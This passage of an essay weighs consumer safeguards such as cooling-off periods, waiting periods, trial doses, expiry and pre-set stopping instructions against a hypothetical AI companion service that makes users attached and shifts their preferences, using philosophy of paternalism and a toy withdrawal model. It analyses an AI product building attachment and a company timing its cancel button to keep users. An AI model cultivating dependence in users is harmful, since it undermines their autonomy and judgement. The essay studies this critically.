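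*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Act would blacklist manipulative interface designs and add an off switch for addictive features. If a warm, relationship-seeking manner counted as an addictive feature, a user of the mood service could turn it off and keep the rest. The British trial suggests that they might not lose much, since people found the cold models just as helpful and liked them more as the weeks went on. But a user who is already attached to the warm version would have to choose to switch it off.

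*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sees significant advances in the proposed Act but leaves open whether it would protect consumers adequately where AI agents are involved. For now, people who subscribe to a companion app online have only the general withdrawal rules. In Europe they usually have fourteen days to withdraw, while in the United States they have no federal right to do so.

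## Which parts of the consumer model carry over

A withdrawal window, notice, refunds and an easy exit would help someone who finds the mood service dull on the second evening. They may do much less for the user who planned on day one to stop using it if they began staying in to talk to it, but on day thirteen is staying in and does not want to stop.

### Notice and refunds

Notice carries over well, provided it comes before the change. A doorstep seller only has to explain the legal right to cancel, but a company selling a preference-changing intervention would also need to explain how its customers tend to change. For example, after a month many people feel sadder when a conversation ends, even if they enjoy the conversations less. A user who learns this on day one can decide whether to let it happen. By day thirteen, the service would have partly changed the preferences they use to judge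 this information, and they might sincerely say they don't mind.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example of someone who has had good notice. Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She values making her own decisions and would find police work frustrating, but she has read research showing that police trainees come to value conformity more. She therefore knows that she would probably end up liking the job, yet she still has to decide whether her present or her future values should guide the choice.

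Notice also has a limit that better wording can't remove. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) mentions an objection by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss that people cannot adequately predict how a wholly new kind of experience would change their outlook. A company can report average effects from a trial, but a new user may still have little idea what those effects would be like to experience.

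A refund returns only the user's money. It is still useful because the user doesn't have to stay to get their money's worth, and the company loses a sale. Payment for a few weeks of unhappiness after leaving would be compensation, which is a separate legal claim. The user would normally have to show that the service had harmed them, and brief sadness would rarely be enough.

### A salesman who never leaves

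Consumer Affairs Victoria says a withdrawal window is most likely to help when buyers had little time to think before signing, or were under pressure or in a temporary emotional state. It is also more likely to help when buyers are likely to change their minds or learn something new before the window closes, and when sellers are likely to behave better because of it. The agency warns that a window has few benefits if problems emerge only long afterwards.

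The mood service meets some of these conditions. People can sign up in a minute, perhaps on a bad evening, and they learn a lot about the service in two weeks. But a user's attachment may become obvious only months later, and a company whose users rarely leave has little reason to change.

A cooling-off period also depends on the seller leaving the buyer alone. At the time of the agency's report, the law in Victoria regulated when doorstep sellers could visit and how long they could stay, and gave buyers three months to cancel if the seller broke those rules. By contrast, the mood service is in contact with the user for half an hour every evening of the cooling-off period, at the user's invitation.

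The simple model of the buyer's decision can show what difference this makes. Let the company sell a prepaid plan for £100, with the same numbers as for the pans. The plan's settled value to the user is £70, the sales influence adds £60 at sign-up, and its fading time is three days. This time, however, the influence settles at 40 percent of its initial size, or £24, instead of fading to nothing. That is close to the share of an AI model's persuasive effect that remained after a month in the British political experiments. If *h* is exit friction and there is no other attachment, the user withdraws once

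70 + 60 × (0.4 + 0.6 · exp(−*t*/3)) + *h* < 100.

The left-hand side eventually falls to 94 + *h*, where *h* is the exit friction in pounds. If leaving takes no effort, the user withdraws after about 5.4 days. With £10 of exit friction, the left-hand side never falls below £104, so the user keeps a plan whose settled value is £30 below its price.

The result depends on how much of the influence remains:

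| Share of the influence that remains | Leaves if there is no exit friction | Leaves if exit friction is £10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | After about 2.9 days | After about 5.4 days |
| 40 percent | After about 5.4 days | Never |
| 60 percent | Never | Never |

An easy exit affects whether the user leaves only when the initial influence partly lasts, which with these numbers means that between a third and a half of it remains. If less remains, the user leaves within fourteen days even if leaving is awkward. If more remains, they stay even if they could leave with one click, because the equal-ease rule removes friction but doesn't reverse the change in what they want.

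Influence could settle at such a level because each conversation renews it. With a fading time of three days, it loses about 28 percent a day. If a conversation every evening added £9.50, influence would rise to about £33.50 after each one and fall back to £24 by the next evening. With no exit friction, this user would want to cancel just before the conversation, when the plan seems worth £94, and to keep it just afterwards, when it seems worth about £103.50. A company could retain such users by showing them the cancel button only at the end of a conversation.

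A closer copy of the doorstep window would pause the service for the last few days before the deadline. After three days without a conversation, the remaining £24 would fall to about £9, and the user would leave even with £10 of exit friction. But people may miss the service most in the first days of a pause, in which case a short pause would make some of them keener to stay. Nobody yet knows how long the pause would have to last.

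### The case for trusting the present user

In the model, the plan is really worth £70 to the user, and any value they place on it above that is due to influence. A user who has come to love the service could reasonably object that it is now worth more than £100 to them and that nobody else is entitled to lower that figure.

People often change for the better through experiences they could not judge beforehand. Pettigrew describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because parenthood might change what mattered most to him. His friends who had become parents still liked their old friends but now valued time with their child more. Few people would tell devoted parents to discount their love for a child because it began after the child arrived.

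Sometimes a person wants their preferences to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, cares only for serious things, but he would like to enjoy frivolity a little more and expects that spending time with his friend Gail will help. A shy person might likewise sign up for the mood service because they hope it will make them enjoy conversation.

A regulator who blocked the user's renewal on day thirteen for their own good would also be acting paternalistically. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for that person's own welfare. The user's opinion on day one has no automatic authority either, because they had never tried the service and were guessing.

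### Approval that the service produced

The argument against relying on the present user is that the service may have produced the user's approval of it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a person who firmly does not want children into adopting. Months later, the new parent learns everything the government did but is glad it happened, because they love the child.

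Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it "as judged by themselves". The adoption campaign passes this test, yet it seems to violate the parent's autonomy. Full disclosure afterwards is also a weak safeguard, because the parent knows exactly what the government did and still approves.

Carter's theory of paternalism makes an exception that bears on such cases, allowing interference when the person actually consents to it. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the conditions under which the person must explicitly agree in advance, agree afterwards, or be disposed to agree when asked or given some relevant information. But in an earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) had ruled out consent gained by "warping" the person's preferences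 or based on missing information or a logical error.

Carter wrote about people who interfere without permission, whereas the user of the mood service signed up freely. The exception still matters because it means a user's contentment on day thirteen does not prove the company did nothing wrong.

Carter's critics attacked the idea of later consent. Van De Veer argued that people keep a right until they give it up, so it is mysterious how consent on Friday could have removed a right the previous Monday. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should think of an intervention that someone is grateful for at first but later regrets. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) replies that changes of mind are a problem for advance consent too, since a patient can waver up to the moment of an operation.

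Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude, using an example of Van De Veer's. Thugs knock out a traveller, who then misses a plane that explodes. The traveller may be very glad to have missed the flight and still want compensation from the thugs. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did and giving up any such claim. By the same reasoning, a user can be glad to have the mood service and still object to how the company got them attached to it.

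Chwang accepts that a person's opinion before brainwashing counts for more than their opinion afterwards, but it is hard to tell brainwashing from ordinary influence. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions, and hardly anyone thinks this is cheating. Chwang answers that brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, but exactly which causes are legitimate remains open.

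One warning sign for an AI service would be that users want it more while liking it less, as some participants in the British chatbot trial did. If they had only discovered how good the service was, their enjoyment should have held up. Another sign would be that users stop wanting the service once they no longer have it. Pettigrew describes someone who wants five minutes on social media, but wants thirty once logged on and regrets the extra time soon after logging off. Most people side with the earlier preference, because the later one was brief and depended on being logged on. They are much less willing to side with the preferences someone had before becoming a parent, because a parent's new preferences last. The mood service might resemble either case, and a long enough break from it would help to show which.

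### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is for a person who has to decide before the change. It treats someone's past, present and future selves as members of a group, gives each a weight, and averages how much each would value an outcome. For example, Aneri's past and present selves value police work at 2, and her future self, as a police officer, would value it at 18. Conservation work would be worth 6 to her throughout. If *w* is the weight of her future self, she should join the police if

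2 × (1 − *w*) + 18 × *w* > 6, which means *w* > 1/4.

If all three selves counted equally, police work would score highest, at about 7.3. Pettigrew thinks equal weights make it too easy for people to abandon their values. Equal weights could even rank learning to like an oppressive society above improving it, if the change in values were large enough. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values resemble those of the present self.

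This has a useful consequence for products that create strong wishes. Another character, Fernando, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave it to his children. If his future self's wishes had a fixed weight, a strong enough wish in retirement would outweigh what he wants now. Pettigrew's proposal gives his future self less weight the further his values move from his present ones, so the strength of the later wish isn't enough by itself. Likewise, a service could not justify itself to a new user merely by making that user desperate to keep it.

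Burri objects that closeness to one's present values is a poor guide when the later values are better. In her example, Fernanda wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity later. Siding with her future self seems reasonable. Pettigrew's theory allows this only because it leaves largely open how much weight to give present and future values, so Burri says it offers limited practical guidance.

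Pettigrew's proposal raises a further difficulty for the mood service, because it gives the most weight to the user's present self. On day one, that self wants to avoid becoming attached. By day thirteen, the user is attached, and the same reasoning favours staying. Pettigrew accepts that preferences may switch like this and argues that it need not be irrational. That may be right, but a regulator would still have to decide which day's preferences should count.

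It is probably best to separate two uses of the present user's opinion. That opinion should normally decide whether the subscription continues, because overruling a competent adult about £30 a month is a large intrusion to prevent a modest loss. This might change if the harm were more serious. Ben Davies observes that when someone competently chooses to risk serious harm, many people feel both permitted and obliged to step in.

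The same opinion should count for much less as evidence that the service has done the user good. Pettigrew gives the example of a reader choosing between a thriller and a romance novel who knows they will be glad of whichever they pick, and so cannot use that future gladness to decide. Users of the mood service may likewise be glad of their choice whether they stayed or left, so high satisfaction among current subscribers shows little about whether joining was wise.

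If the present user decides, the most promising safeguards are those that people use before the change or set up beforehand for later.

### Waiting before the first session

A waiting period before the first session lets people reconsider while the service has not yet affected them. Consumer Affairs Victoria describes such delays as a buffer between deciding to buy something and receiving it, which keeps people from using it on impulse, and gives this as one reason for delaying firearm purchases and large payouts to gamblers.

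Some of the best evidence comes from *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017). In American states with waiting-period laws, a buyer typically waits two to seven days for the gun. The paper covers every change to these laws from 1970 to 2014 and compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere. It controls for background checks, poverty, income, alcohol consumption, age and other factors.

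Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. Other kinds of homicide did not change significantly, so people who had to wait apparently did not kill by other means.

States that choose to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again found a 17 percent reduction. They could not control for some factors, such as changes in policing or drug use, but two similar results from different sets of law changes make a coincidence less likely.

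The result for suicide is weaker, although it is closer to the mood service case because the wait protects the buyer. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent over the full period, but this finding did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their estimates also suggest that a few people turned to other methods.

This kind of wait works when a dangerous state of mind passes before the person gets the product. It would help someone who signs up for the mood service after a miserable day and feels better by the weekend. Someone who has been lonely for a year will be just as lonely after three days, so the wait would do little for them, and it would delay any help the service could give.

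Medicine has waiting periods too. In the 1970s, the US government adopted a thirty-day wait between consent and sterilisation for patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The operation is hard to reverse, which is an obvious reason to give patients time to think. But a woman who signs the form too late in pregnancy may be unable to have the operation while she is in hospital for the birth, even if she has wanted it for years. The handgun results can't show whether such a wait prevents enough regret to justify that delay, since a patient planning an operation is usually in a very different state from an angry person buying a gun.

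A waiting period also cannot teach people what they can learn only by using a service. Someone who waits three days, or thirty, to start using the mood service still does not know what it is like to talk to it every evening. Australia's ban on early supply has the same drawback.

### Confirming while still unaffected

Opt-in confirmation goes further than a waiting period, because the mood service would never start unless the user confirmed. Harrison argues that such a rule would not hurt a good product, because customers who want it badly enough will opt in. That argument works for pans, but it works for a preference-changing service only if users confirm before the first session. After a month of conversations, the service itself may have caused users to want it badly, and almost every attached user would confirm.

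Giving people two quiet days before they confirm a service may correct for a pushy advertisement, but it may not correct for their own optimism about the service. Harrison points out that people who sign up have to imagine what a service will be like, and tend to imagine that something new will improve their lives. People who are tired or depressed may also be the most likely to let a useful service lapse.

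### Small first doses

A small, reversible first step lets people learn from experience before much has changed. The mood service could start with a single conversation, or one a week, and ask the user to choose again before moving to one every evening. It could also start with a plainer manner and let users make it warmer later.

A trial period has to be short compared with how quickly the service changes the user. In the British study, most of the difference in attachment between warm and cold chatbots had appeared by the end of the first week, so a seven-day trial would be too long. A single conversation is safer, but the user would see a warm service at its most appealing and learn little about what it is like to miss it.

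Some interventions can't be given in small doses. A program that rids people of a fear of flying in one session, for example, can't remove a tenth of the fear as a sample. Even where a smaller dose is possible, someone has to test whether its effects fade before anyone can know that it is reversible. A company that had done this could tell users how long the effects last.

### Expiry with a break

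Automatic expiry would help attached users more if they had to take a break before renewing. For example, the mood service could close for two weeks after each quarter and then invite the user to sign up again. Unlike a withdrawal window, this would let the user decide with both three months' experience of the service and some distance from it.

The break would also be a rough test of whether the user wants to continue, much like asking GPT-4o's users some months later whether they would go back. But two weeks may be too short for a strong attachment to fade, so a user might return out of craving. Another might not return because renewing is a chore, even though the service was good for them. A compulsory break would be cruel to someone who relies on the service during a crisis, so the rule would need exceptions, which companies could interpret too broadly. Companies might also offer a similar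 product for use during the break.

### Instructions for a later self

On the first day, the user said they would want to stop if they began staying in. A stopping instruction would require the company to act on that wish. It might read, "If I use this on more than five evenings a week for a month, close my account for two weeks." The user could instead name a friend to decide whether the condition had been met.

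Pettigrew's everyday examples are people who install an app that limits their time on social media, or who tell a gambling site not to let them play beyond a certain point. Under Carter's theory, explicit agreement in advance can justify the interference. Regulators also don't have to decide what a good life is, because the user has set the standard.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, which Pettigrew retells, shows what a trusted person might have to do. The nobleman, a young socialist, signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke it. The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it, but Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the older man is, in an ethically important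 sense, a different person from the one she made the promise to.

That explanation is hard to apply to two weeks with a chatbot. A user who now prefers evenings at home is still the same person in almost every way that matters, and most friends would feel uncomfortable holding them to a remark from two weeks ago. Parfit's reasoning is more persuasive the more deeply an intervention changes someone, but a deeply changed person also has the most to lose from having to live by values they no longer hold.

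Pettigrew calls a related difficulty the binding problem. Removing an option from one's future self may reduce that self's autonomy, even if it helps the person direct their life as a whole. The answer to this problem depends on whether autonomy belongs to the self at a given time or to the whole person, which philosophers have not settled. Chwang doubts that one clear-headed moment should always govern what follows, and gives the example of a creature that likes its red hat except during one five-minute spell of lucidity.

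A temporary pause avoids the worst of this conflict. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that people may stop someone whose judgement seems seriously impaired without knowing that the person will approve, but that further interference is wrong if the person then objects. A stopping instruction could follow the same pattern, even for users whose judgement is only mildly affected. When the condition was met, the account would close for two weeks. If the user still wanted to return afterwards, neither the company nor the friend could refuse.

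Instructions have practical limits too. People have to foresee the change well enough to describe it, and a sign such as "staying in more" may be harmless in winter. The company would have to monitor use, which some people would dislike. A trusted friend may be out of touch, disapprove of chatbots in general, or not want the job. Someone in a controlling relationship might be pressured into naming their partner, so users should be able to name nobody.

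### How the adaptations compare

The differences are clearest for users who sign up in a low mood that soon passes, users who forget they have a subscription, and users who become attached in a way they had hoped to avoid.

| Safeguard | Low mood that passes | Forgotten subscription | Unwanted attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day wait before the first session | Helps if the user cancels in time | No help | No help |
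| Confirmation before the first session | Order lapses unless confirmed | No help | No help |
| One trial session, then a fresh choice | User can stop before much has changed | No help | Helps only if the user notices it at once |
| Expiry with one-click renewal | Limits the cost | Ends the charges | Little help |
| Expiry followed by a break | Limits the cost | Ends the charges | Helps if the wish fades during the break |
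| Stopping instruction or trusted person | Little help | Little help | Helps if the user foresaw the change |

The mood service could reasonably combine confirmation before the first conversation, expiry every few months and an optional stopping instruction. A compulsory break would need better evidence that many users regret their attachment once they are away from the service, because it would also apply to every satisfied user.

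The order matters more for faster interventions. The one-session program for fear of flying has nothing to expire, no later dose to refuse and no time for a friend to notice a change. Clear notice, a wait and a confirmation would all have to come before the session, and the customer would choose without having experienced any of the program.
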